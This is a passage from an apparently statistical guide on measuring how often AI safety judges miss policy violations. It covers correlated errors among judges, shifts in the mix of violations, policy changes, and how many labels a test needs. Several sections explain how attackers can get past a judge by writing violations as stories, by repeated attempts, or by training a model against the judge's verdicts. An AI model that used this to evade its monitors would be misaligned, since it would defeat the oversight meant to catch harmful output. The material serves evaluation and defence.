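V_J is the variance between judges, V_I is the variance between items, and V_R is the remaining variance, including that from luck and from particular judges' weaknesses on particular items. Adding judges shrinks the contributions of V_J and V_R but not that of V_I.

For an average miss rate of 20%, the variance of a single verdict is 0.16. Suppose differences between judges make up 10% of it, differences between items 40%, and the rest 50%. With 50 violations, the standard errors in percentage points are:

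| Judges | Standard error from the spread between judges | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Adding more judges cannot bring the correct figure below 3.6 points. The firearms studies have a similar weakness, because examiners compared bullets from the same few guns.

Sharing items does help to show which of two judges is better, because an item's difficulty affects both judges and largely cancels out of the comparison. With the same variances, the standard error of the difference between two judges is 5.7 points if they read the same 50 violations and 7.6 points if each reads its own 50. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a paired analysis for this reason.

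Large differences in difficulty are easy to find in real tests. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten AI models could find 95 known security vulnerabilities in published software. A vulnerability that a model fails to report is a miss in much the same sense as a violation that a safety judge fails to flag. In one version of the experiment, each model made four attempts per vulnerability. All ten models found the same 21 vulnerabilities, and no model found another 11. If the models had succeeded and failed independently at their own average rates, we would expect fewer than one vulnerability in each group.

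Kohli found the same pattern in judgments about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### A model with judge and item effects

The crossed model gives every judge and every item its own effect. If p_ij is the probability that judge j misses violation i, then

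log[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)] = a_j + b_i

The judge effect a_j is higher for a judge that misses more violations, and the item effect b_i is higher for a violation that is harder to spot. Adding a constant to every judge effect and subtracting it from every item effect leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the analyst usually sets the average item effect to zero.

For example, take a strict judge with an effect of −3, a lenient one with −1, an easy violation with −2 and a hard one with +2:

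| | Easy violation | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 0.7% | 27% |
| Lenient judge | 5% | 73% |

The lenient judge's odds of a miss are 7.4 times the strict judge's for both violations.

This is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960 for educational tests. In his version, the probability of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. The model is the simplest form of item response theory, the family of models that many standardized tests use. According to *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), researchers have used an extended version to study how severely and consistently language models grade students' work.

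The crossed model and the beta-binomial model both allow judges to differ, but the beta-binomial model treats all violations as interchangeable. It requires only the number of violations and misses for each judge, and its marginal likelihood has an exact formula. The crossed model requires a record of which violations each judge missed. Analysts usually give its judge and item effects normal distributions, whose standard deviations show how much judges and items vary, and they have to approximate the likelihood numerically.

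The crossed model can compare judges that read different items, because it estimates how hard each judge's items were. Luby and Kadane used it this way for inconclusive verdicts in the firearms study, where some examiners judged as few as three matching pairs.

Such models can be extended with further effects. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for ratings of hate speech, a task closer to a safety judge's work. It puts the hatefulness of each comment, the severity of each rater and the difficulty of each survey question on one scale. (A severe rater in that model needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, and so corresponds to a lenient safety judge.) A model for a test with families of similar items could add an effect for each family in the same way.

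The crossed model assumes that a judge's advantage is the same on every item, which is not always true of real judges. In the English test, rewriting violations as stories seemed to make most judges miss more of them, but not Llama Guard 3.

Item response models can include several abilities for this reason. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted such models to 192 language models' answers to more than 5,000 safety questions and found three broad dimensions: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of context-dependent harm. Language models that scored higher on two tests that reward refusing harmful requests tended to score lower on a test that penalises refusing harmless ones. The study did not measure judges, but a single scale for judges could mix strictness with skill in the same way.

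### Adding a beta-binomial term

When a judge reads each item several times, an analyst can combine the crossed model with the beta-binomial. Simecek and colleagues use the Rasch formula for the average probability that a model finds a vulnerability. They then let the number found in n_ij attempts vary around it:

y_ij ~ BetaBin(n_ij, κp_ij, κ(1 − p_ij))

Here p_ij is the probability of finding the vulnerability, and attempts that don't find it are misses. The concentration κ plays the same role as s, but each group is now one model paired with one item. A low κ means some models are much better or worse on particular vulnerabilities than expected from their general strength. After allowing for strength and difficulty, the correlation between two attempts by the same model at the same vulnerability is 1/(κ + 1).

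Simecek and colleagues compared the versions by their expected log predictive density, a measure of how well a model predicts data left out of the fit. The beta-binomial version scored 155.0 higher than the binomial one, with a standard error of 21.4, so judge and item effects alone did not fully explain the results. The beta-binomial version did not improve when it allowed some vulnerabilities to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

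Buran and Čadek (2026), in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, fitted the same kind of model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools. The beta-binomial term markedly improved the fit on both. It hardly changed the ranking of the agents (the correlation between rankings was at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A simpler model may therefore be enough for a company choosing the best of several judges, as long as the company does not rely on that model's intervals to decide whether a small difference is real.

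*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* estimated κ at about 6.8, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.13, from an experiment in which 50 models each made ten attempts to find 50 vulnerabilities. The researchers had chosen vulnerabilities that models found on some attempts and missed on others. A test that also included vulnerabilities with consistent results could well have a higher correlation.

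### Do related judges make the same mistakes?

An item effect makes all judges somewhat alike, because the same violations are hard for all of them. Judges from the same company or built on the same model might be more alike than the item effect alone would make them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

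On the larger leaderboard, being from the same company raised two models' agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, being from the same company raised it by only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase.

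These agreement rates do not apply directly to safety verdicts, because two judges that both miss a violation have necessarily made the same mistake. For yes-or-no verdicts, the useful measure is whether judges are wrong on the same items.

In Kohli's study, errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same company (0.44 on average) than between models from different companies (0.39). The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini models. Disagreement among people about an item, a measure of how hard it is for them, accounted for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy compared with independent judges. An operator therefore cannot identify the violations that fool a panel just by looking for those on which people disagree.

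Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that chose the better of two responses. One of their data sets, PKU-SafeRLHF, concerns the safety of AI responses. Three frontier judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had an average error correlation of 0.60 on it, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.29.

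Wrong labels may account for some of the 0.60. If a reference label is wrong, the scoring marks every judge that gets the item right as wrong, so accurate judges appear to share nearly all their mistakes. The three frontier judges matched the labels on only 71% of these pairs, compared with 92% on RewardBench, a more general test, so disputed labels are a real possibility. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their ten open-weight judges. But those judges made many errors, so wrong labels would affect their correlation less than they would affect the correlation among accurate judges.

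The evidence on model families was mixed here too. Open-weight judges built on the same model made less similar errors than other judges on RewardBench but more similar errors on another data set. Errors were least similar between groups of unequal ability, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one on RewardBench.

### What shared errors do to a panel

Companies sometimes combine several judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The beta-binomial model shows how much correlation reduces the benefit, if the groups are now items and the beta distribution describes how likely each violation is to get past a judge. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of violations:

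| Correlation between judges on one violation | Majority vote misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 19.0% | 10.9% |

At a correlation of 0.6, majority voting is hardly better than using one judge. Flagging any item that at least one of the three judges flags still halves the miss rate, to about one violation in nine, but an operator who assumed independence would expect fewer than one in 100. This rule also raises the false-alarm rate, because the panel passes an acceptable item only if all three judges do.

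The panels in Hossain and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the majority vote of the three frontier judges was right 68% of the time, slightly below the judges' average individual accuracy of 71%. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was right 71% of the time. On RewardBench, however, the three frontier judges scored 93% and the mixed panel 92%, even though the frontier judges' errors were more correlated. Adding judges that make independent errors helps little if those judges are much less accurate.

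Combining different models helped more clearly in the search for software vulnerabilities, where one success is enough. One attempt by each of the four leading models found an average of 68 of the 95 vulnerabilities, while four attempts by the strongest model found 65. For panels that check facts, *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often judges accept the same false claims and, when the risk is high, checking the claims the panel accepts against sources. A safety team could treat its panel's "acceptable" verdicts similarly.

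Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes differences look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs of responses and tested whether the ten judges preferred the reference answer. In one category, the result was significant in 79% of samples when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation.

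### What the remedies need from the data

| Remedy | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| Clustered beta-binomial model | A family label for every item, and each judge's misses by family |
| Grouping by embeddings | The text of every item, and some hand-labelled groups to check the result |
| One observation per item | Every judge's verdict on every item |
| Crossed model | A record of which judge gave which verdict on which item, with enough overlap to connect the judges |
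| Crossed model with a beta-binomial term | The same record, with repeated verdicts by the same judge on the same item |
| Error correlations for a panel | Verdicts from all the judges on the same labelled violations |

The easiest approach is to treat each item as one observation, averaging the judges' verdicts on each violation and calculating the interval from those averages. This interval accounts for the choice of items but applies only to the judges tested. A crossed model can account for the choice of both items and judges, but with four judges it will estimate the variation between judges as poorly as the simple beta-binomial model does.

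Estimating κ requires repeated verdicts. With only one verdict per judge and item, every value of κ fits the data equally well. This was the case for the paid testers who each saw one dangerous command.

For panels, the number of labelled violations matters more than the number of labelled items. Kohli's estimate of how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to stabilised after about 200 items, but his judges were wrong on about a third of them. A judge that misses 5% of violations would make only ten errors in 200 violations, too few to show reliably whether another judge makes the same ones.

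All of these remedies need more data than published totals such as "6 misses in 50". Luby and Kadane found that most forensic studies do not release individual responses, so other researchers cannot run a crossed analysis. A developer that tests safety judges can avoid this problem by publishing one row per verdict, with the judge configuration, the item, its family and the correct label. If the items are too dangerous to release, the developer can identify items and families by code numbers, and others can still fit the clustered and crossed models.

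## What goes wrong when violations in use differ from those in the test?

A judge's miss rate depends on the mix of violations. If violations in use are harder to recognise than those in the test, the judge will miss a larger share of them, and the interval estimated from the test will not reflect this.

Medical tests have the same problem. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) had the same two pathologists look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach tissue from patients in Portugal and Mozambique. A genetic test determined which samples were infected. The pathologists missed 4 of 104 infections in the Portuguese samples (3.8%) and 32 of 95 in the Mozambican samples (34%). The likely reason is that the Mozambican samples more often contained few bacteria. Among the infections they found, 21% were mild in Mozambique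 and 5% in Portugal.

Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that most errors occur in cases close to the line between healthy and ill. In their simulations, with one-fifth of people ill in both cases, a test missed 15% of ill people when severity varied gradually across the population, but 2% when most people were clearly healthy or clearly ill. A safety test made up of blatant violations and harmless small talk resembles the second case, and would make a judge look better than it is.

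The kind of violation affects miss rates, as does its severity. In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 judges on violations of policies from eight fields. (*Poly-Guard* is a data set, not the judge PolyGuard from the Chinese test.) Language models wrote the violations to break particular rules. The table gives the miss rates of three judges in four areas, including the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

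| Judge | Cybersecurity | GDPR | Legal practice | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 24% | 97% | 34% | 71% |
| WildGuard | 14% | 10% | 36% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 10% | 12% | 26% | 45% |

A beta-binomial fit cannot detect that miss rates depend on the kind of violation if every judge reads the same kind. The three judges miss 16% of cybersecurity violations on average and 55% of those in code generation. Testing more judges on cybersecurity would narrow the interval around the cybersecurity rate but provide no information about the code generation rate. The spread between judges also depends on the kind of violation. The miss rates of Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard differ by 10 percentage points on cybersecurity, 87 on the GDPR and 2 on legal practice. The mean miss rate μ and the concentration s are therefore both specific to the mix of violations tested.

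The forensic error rates likewise belong to the guns that Chumbley and colleagues chose, whose consecutively machined barrels made comparison harder.

### Judging responses to attacks

Researchers often use judges to measure how well a model resists attempts to get harmful help from it, known as attacks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges are accurate enough for this. They tried five kinds of attack on four models, using 100 requests chosen at random from HarmBench, a standard collection of 400 harmful requests. The models were two sizes of Google's Gemma, a Llama model from Meta and a Qwen model from Alibaba.

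A first judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged. They scored each one from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. A response that tried to comply counted as harmful even if its instructions would not work.

The paper's abstract gives 6,642 labels and its introduction 6,442. The first figure is right, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses and hired annotators labelled 4,272. Of these responses, 1,437 (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless, but the paper swaps the two percentages. Its statement that high scores were rarer than low ones supports this correction. More than three-quarters of the responses that the first judge flagged and people labelled were therefore false alarms.

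Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the labelled responses. The sample had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each pair of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

Accuracy varied with the attack, the model under attack and the kind of harm. When the attack was a direct request, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of the Llama model's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma model's. Smaller models' responses were slightly harder to judge overall. A different threshold would not have helped much. JailJudge gave a harmful response from the Llama model a higher score than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

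J is the flag rate on violations minus the flag rate on acceptable items. In a balanced set, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the HarmBench judge's two results correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16. The correction formula divides by J, so at 0.16 an error of one percentage point in the reported violation rate becomes an error of about six points in the corrected rate. At −0.10, the judge does worse than chance because it flags acceptable items more often than violations.

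Some requests were much easier to judge than others. Keeping only the 41 easiest raised average accuracy from 57% (in the text) or 53% (in a figure caption) to 70%. Schwinn and colleagues chose these requests by how accurately they were judged in the same data, so part of the improvement is probably luck.

### What the first judge's screening hides

The study has verification bias because people labelled only the responses that the first judge flagged, so we cannot tell from it what that judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues had a practical reason, since some attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them failed.

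The screening also affects the other four judges' results. Suppose an experiment produces 9,000 harmless responses and the first judge flags 900 of them. A second judge flags 450 of those 900, but only 81 of the other 8,100. Its false-alarm rate is 50% on the responses that reached the human labellers and 5.9% on all harmless responses. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so the real study probably overstates the four judges' false-alarm rates. It probably understates their miss rates, because it leaves out violations the first judge missed.

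The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to responses that one judge has already flagged. This still matters to anyone who uses a second judge to confirm the first one's flags, but it does not mean that judges are right only half the time on all responses to attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues also correct the attacks' success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, this made the attack that had seemed strongest the weakest. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back successful attacks the judge missed. Accounting for those would require labels for responses the judge passed.

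### When the policy changes

An operator may also adopt a new policy under which previously acceptable items are violations. A judge that still applies the old policy will miss them.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow such changes. The researchers gave 13 judges a standard policy and two altered ones. The first altered policy allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any sexual content. The second banned any mention of a sensitive topic, even neutral information such as where to find help. Human annotators had recorded each prompt's topic and severity, so the researchers could determine the right answer under each policy.

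On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts but should have changed more than 15%. Removing the standard policy from their instructions changed their accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. This suggests that the judges mostly applied the idea of safety they had learned in training. They could follow an unfamiliar rule if it did not conflict with that idea. Most were more than 95% accurate under an invented policy that banned only ball sports.

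Suppose a judge misses 10 of 100 violations. A new policy then turns another 60 items in the test into violations, and the judge starts flagging 20 of them. Its miss rate rises from 10% to 31% (50 of 160), although it handles the original violations as before.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that judges respond to some policy changes. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts for five judges. All but one of the 516 changed verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe".

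The two findings are compatible. A request to be more lenient moves every verdict in one direction, while Alloula and colleagues' first altered policy reversed particular rules. Weng and colleagues also report the direction of the changes, which does not show whether each new verdict was correct. Another test of specific rules produced results closer to those of Alloula and colleagues. In *LPG* (2026), researchers removed only the rule that an item had broken, so the right verdict became "safe". Three models switched to "safe" in 36%, 64% and 82% of cases, and the one built specifically as a safety judge switched least often. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports similar inconsistency in judges of images.

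A policy's wording can change a judge's verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the beginning, which changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's normal variation between runs. The largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such effect on average. An operator that rewrites its policy therefore changes the judge configuration as well as the set of violations.

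Alloula and colleagues found that judges changed more than twice as many verdicts when asked to sort prompts into "category 1" and "category 2" instead of "unsafe" and "safe". Accuracy under the first altered policy rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. But when the judges assessed the models' responses under the stricter policy, renaming the categories lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, so it is not a reliable fix. It is safer to relabel the old test items under the new policy, run the judge on them with the new instructions and count its misses again.

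### Reweighting for a known change of mix

If the policy stays the same and only the mix changes, an operator may be able to correct the miss rate without a new test. The HarmBench judge missed 12% of violations in their original form and 36% of those rewritten as stories, according to *Know Thy Judge*. The miss rate for any mixture of the two is a weighted average:

miss rate = (share of ordinary text × 0.12) + (share of narrative text × 0.36)

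If 10% of the violations in a test are narrative, the judge misses 14.4% of all violations in the test. If 60% of the violations in use are narrative, the same judge misses 26.4% of all violations, nearly twice the rate in the test.

The same formula works with beta-binomial estimates. An analyst fits the model to each category separately, then averages the mean rates, weighting each by its category's share of violations in use. The uncertainty in each rate carries over to the average. With 50 violations per category, and treating the two sets as separate samples, the 95% interval for the 26.4% estimate is about 18% to 35%.

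This works only if the operator can sort violations into categories and has tested the judge on every category that occurs in use. If a new kind of violation appears, the operator has no miss rate to multiply by its share. Partial pooling also moves the estimates for categories with few test violations towards the average across categories. This has little effect on the overall estimate while such a category is rare in use, but a large effect once it becomes common.

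The operator must also know each category's share of the violations in use, which is not the same as its share of all traffic. Counting the violations the judge catches gives the wrong shares, because the judge catches some categories more often than others. The HarmBench judge would catch 352 of 400 ordinary violations and 384 of 600 narrative violations. Narrative text would then make up 52% of the catches but 60% of the violations. Using the 52% would give a miss rate of 24.5%. Dividing each count by the category's catch rate (352/0.88 and 384/0.64) recovers the true numbers if reviewers have removed the false alarms and the catch rates still hold.

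The miss rate within each category also has to stay the same. This is the hardest condition to check, and the data on stomach infections show how it can fail. If every infection the pathologists missed was mild, they missed 4 of 9 mild infections in the Portuguese samples (44%) and 32 of 45 in the Mozambican ones (71%). Reweighting by severity would then explain only part of the difference between the countries. The difference in miss rates for mild infections could be chance, since the Portuguese samples included only nine, but "mild" may also cover a range of cases that differed between the two countries.

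A judge's error rates can also change when it moves from one AI model's responses to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well judges recognised correct answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.38 on answers from a Qwen model but only 0.09 on answers from a Gemma model. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, one corrected comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. These judges assessed correctness, but a safety judge's miss rate could depend on the model in the same way.

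The correction formula still works when the share of violations changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) confirm in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they will. In medicine, a population with less disease often has milder cases too, which are harder to detect. Violations in ordinary traffic could likewise be both rarer and subtler than those in a test.

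Unlabelled items from the new mix are not enough to determine the judge's miss rate on that mix. Two sets of traffic could contain the same text and receive the same verdicts but differ in which items are violations, for example because the policies differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a similar result in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* for judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts: without assumptions about how the labels relate to the items and scores, no method can use unlabelled data to guarantee a good correction for a new task.

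In their experiments on whether answers were correct, a correction based on 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for a correction carried over from another task. The two corrections used slightly different formulas, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result suggests a few labels from the new mix can be more useful than many from the old one.

### When the judge's verdicts select the items

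Using a judge can change the mix of violations. If a developer uses the judge to decide which responses to keep, or trains a model to produce responses that the judge passes, the remaining violations are concentrated among those the judge misses.

Suppose a judge has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 100 of 1,000 responses are violations. If the developer keeps only the responses the judge passes, 20 violations and 855 acceptable responses remain. This reduces the share of violations from 10% to 2.3%, but the judge's miss rate on the remaining violations is 100%, because it has already passed all of them. If its verdicts do not vary between runs, running it again will flag nothing, however many violations remain.

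The selection changes which responses are in the final set, so the judge's original miss rate of 20% would not apply to the remaining responses even if people labelled them all correctly. This is a different problem from verification bias, in which reviewers don't check the responses that the judge passed.

Because judges share many of their mistakes, a second judge catches fewer of the violations the first one missed than its own test would suggest. If both judges have a miss rate of 20%, the second misses 36% of these remaining violations when the correlation between their verdicts on the same violation is 0.2, and 68% when it is 0.6.

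Training has a more gradual effect. Suppose a model produces 1,000 violations in a month, 900 of a kind that the judge always catches and 100 of a kind that it always misses. Training against the judge's verdicts removes nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second. The next month, the judge catches 90 violations and misses 100, so its miss rate rises from 10% to 53%. A developer who still assumed a 10% miss rate would see 90 confirmed violations and estimate 100 in total instead of 190.

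In this example, the model is safer than before because violations have fallen by 81%, but the developer sees a fall of 90% and underestimates how many violations remain. If training also made the second kind more common, violations could rise while flags fell.

Violations from after the training would probably be harder to catch than those from before, so the two are no longer exchangeable. A beta-binomial fit to violations from before the training would still give an interval around 10%, no matter how many judges had read them.

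*A Coin Flip for Safety* offers evidence of the opposite kind of selection, in which attacks search for responses that a judge will flag as harmful. This concentrates false alarms rather than misses. Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed, suggesting that further searching did not find more harmful responses. The study has no comparable evidence on misses, because people did not label the responses that the first judge passed.

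### Random samples and worst-case tests

A miss rate from a random sample is still useful for ordinary traffic, where most users are not trying to get past the judge. The sample contains each kind of violation in roughly the proportion in which it occurs, including kinds nobody has thought of, so the operator doesn't need a list of categories or weights. The operator can use the miss rate to estimate how many violations get through and to correct a reported violation rate. As the mix of violations changes, the operator needs new samples, including one after any training that used the judge's verdicts.

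The average miss rate is much less informative when somebody is trying to get past the judge and can choose the form of a violation. If an attacker knows that the HarmBench judge is weaker on stories and uses only those, the expected miss rate is 36%, whether stories make up 10% of ordinary violations or 60%. The attacker can also look for the kinds of stories the judge misses most often, so even 36% may be too low.

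Attackers can also try repeatedly, and one success may be enough. If a judge misses 10% of violations and its verdicts on different attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 20 attempts is 88%. A judge whose miss rate seems acceptable for accidental violations may therefore offer little protection against a determined attacker, unless the operator notices the failed attempts and acts on them.

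A judge that will face attackers therefore needs tests in which skilled people or automated searches look for violations it misses. Kang and colleagues found that most of their 19 judges remained vulnerable to such attacks. These tests can show that a weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing may have been too short or too narrow. The violations found are also not a random sample, because the testers kept looking until they found misses. An operator should report them separately and leave them out of the beta-binomial fit, because including them would raise the estimated miss rate for ordinary traffic without measuring how often an attacker would succeed.

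## How many judges and labelled violations are needed, and how can the fit be checked?

A random sample of ordinary traffic contains few violations, and people have to label each one. A developer with a limited number of labels has to choose between testing more judge configurations and testing each one on more violations. The better choice depends on whether the developer wants to estimate the average miss rate of a class of judges or the miss rate of one configuration.

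### More configurations or more violations?

Suppose J configurations each read n violations of their own. The number that one configuration misses has variance nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same configuration. If the configurations are independent, these variances add up. The estimated mean is the total number of misses divided by Jn, so its variance is

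Var(mean) = μ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(Jn) = μ(1 − μ)[ρ/J + (1 − ρ)/(Jn)]

More violations per configuration shrink only the term with n in it. With μ = 0.10 and ρ = 0.18, as in the example of eight configurations, the standard errors are:

| Configurations | Violations each | Total labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 4.7 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.5 |
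| 20 | 20 | 400 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 2.4 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 1.5 |

Spreading 400 labels over 40 configurations halves the standard error, while unlimited labels for the same eight configurations barely change it. The design in the last row has the smallest standard error, but one verdict per configuration is not enough to estimate how much the configurations differ.

A developer who wants a standard error of 2 percentage points could test 59 configurations on 10 violations each (590 labels) or 45 configurations on 50 each (2,250 labels). With 40 or fewer configurations, no number of labels would be enough. If setting up a configuration costs C and a label costs c, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to test each configuration on n = √[(C/c)(1 − ρ)/ρ] violations. When a configuration costs as much as 20 labels, n is about 10.

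*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models on programming problems, where even unlimited attempts at a problem would be equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones.

The table assumes that each labelled violation goes to one configuration. But an AI judge can reuse violations that people have already labelled for another judge, and the only added expense is computing. Suppose differences between violations account for 40% of the variance of a single verdict. If all 40 configurations judge all 400 violations, the standard error of the mean falls slightly, from 2.4 to 2.2 points, and the estimate of each configuration's miss rate becomes much more precise. If only eight configurations judge all 400, the standard error is 4.6 points. Whenever configurations share violations, the analysis has to account for the overlap.

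In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) calculated how extra judges would affect the standard error of a real safety test. Three judges rated 141 responses from four language models. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using more judges on fewer responses would reduce the standard error by 9% at the same cost. Using three judges and three prompts on all the responses would reduce it by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more prompts and eight repeats of every verdict would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of the original design.

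These ratings had no correct labels to compare with, so the results apply to the precision of a safety score, not of a miss rate. Three judges are also too few to estimate the judges' share of the variance well. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes simulated studies with three phrasings of a judge's instructions. The share of variance due to real differences between responses was about 85%, but the middle 90% of the studies' estimates ranged from 67% to 99%.

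Studies of human raters also need more raters once the analysis follows each rater across items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters for one data set rose from 40 to 100.

### When only one configuration matters

An operator that runs one fixed configuration should use all its labels on that configuration. If the configuration misses about 10% of violations, 400 labels give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Dividing the labels equally among eight configurations would leave 50 for the one in use and raise its standard error to 4.2 points. The 350 verdicts on the other configurations would help very little, because with s = 4.5 the group mean counts only as much as 4.5 extra labelled violations.

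For a miss rate near 10%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 140 labelled violations, and plus or minus 3 points requires about 385. An operator still choosing between configurations should run all the candidates on the same labelled violations.

### What zero misses can show

If a configuration misses none of 50 violations, the usual interval runs from 0% to 0%, because the formula for the standard error gives zero. Bowyer and colleagues use this failure as an argument against the formula in small tests. A better upper limit is the miss rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

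(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For n = 50, the exact answer is 5.8% and the 3/n rule gives 6%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who read about operations with no reported complications.

By the same formula, a judge must catch 59 violations without a miss to rule out a miss rate of 5%, 299 to rule out 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to harmful outputs from AI models and points out that ruling out one rate is easier than telling two rates apart. For a judge, 299 catches in a row would rule out a 1% miss rate but favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of only about 4.5. Reaching a factor of ten would take 458 catches in a row.

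All these numbers assume independent verdicts. If the 50 violations came from ten templates and the judge always caught either all or none of the violations from a template, the upper limit would be 26%.

A prior distribution can lower the limit. The table compares several for the configuration with no misses in 50:

| Prior | Estimated miss rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.8% |
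| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Fitted to the eight configurations by moments (s = 4.5) | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Fitted to them by maximum likelihood (s = 7.2) | 1.3% | 4.3% |

Statisticians often use either the flat prior or the Jeffreys prior as a neutral starting point. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that such priors give very different results when the count is zero, so neither is neutral. The Jeffreys prior lowers the limit to 3.8% without any data from other configurations, because it makes rates near zero more likely. Part of the reduction from the group fits therefore comes from the shape of the beta distribution near zero, where the data provide little information.

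Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what is known. For a judge, results from similar configurations are a good source if the developer tested them on the same kind of violations and includes every configuration. Suppose the company left out its two worst configurations, which missed 9 and 20 violations. The remaining six would look almost identical, with s at about 215, and the estimate for the one that missed 4 of 50 would fall from 8.2% to 4.5%, even though its own results hadn't changed.

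Using the upper limit for an error rate can also be less cautious than using the average. In a case that Winkler and colleagues describe, a newborn was the first to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit for the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, while the average rate under their prior gave 5.3%.

The same problem arises when correcting a reported violation rate. Suppose a judge raised no false alarms on 3,000 acceptable items, misses 10% of violations and flags 0.12% of traffic. The corrected violation rate is 0.02% if the false-alarm rate is set to its upper limit of 0.1%, but nearly 0.1% if it is set to its average under a flat prior.

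### When the prior supplies the answer

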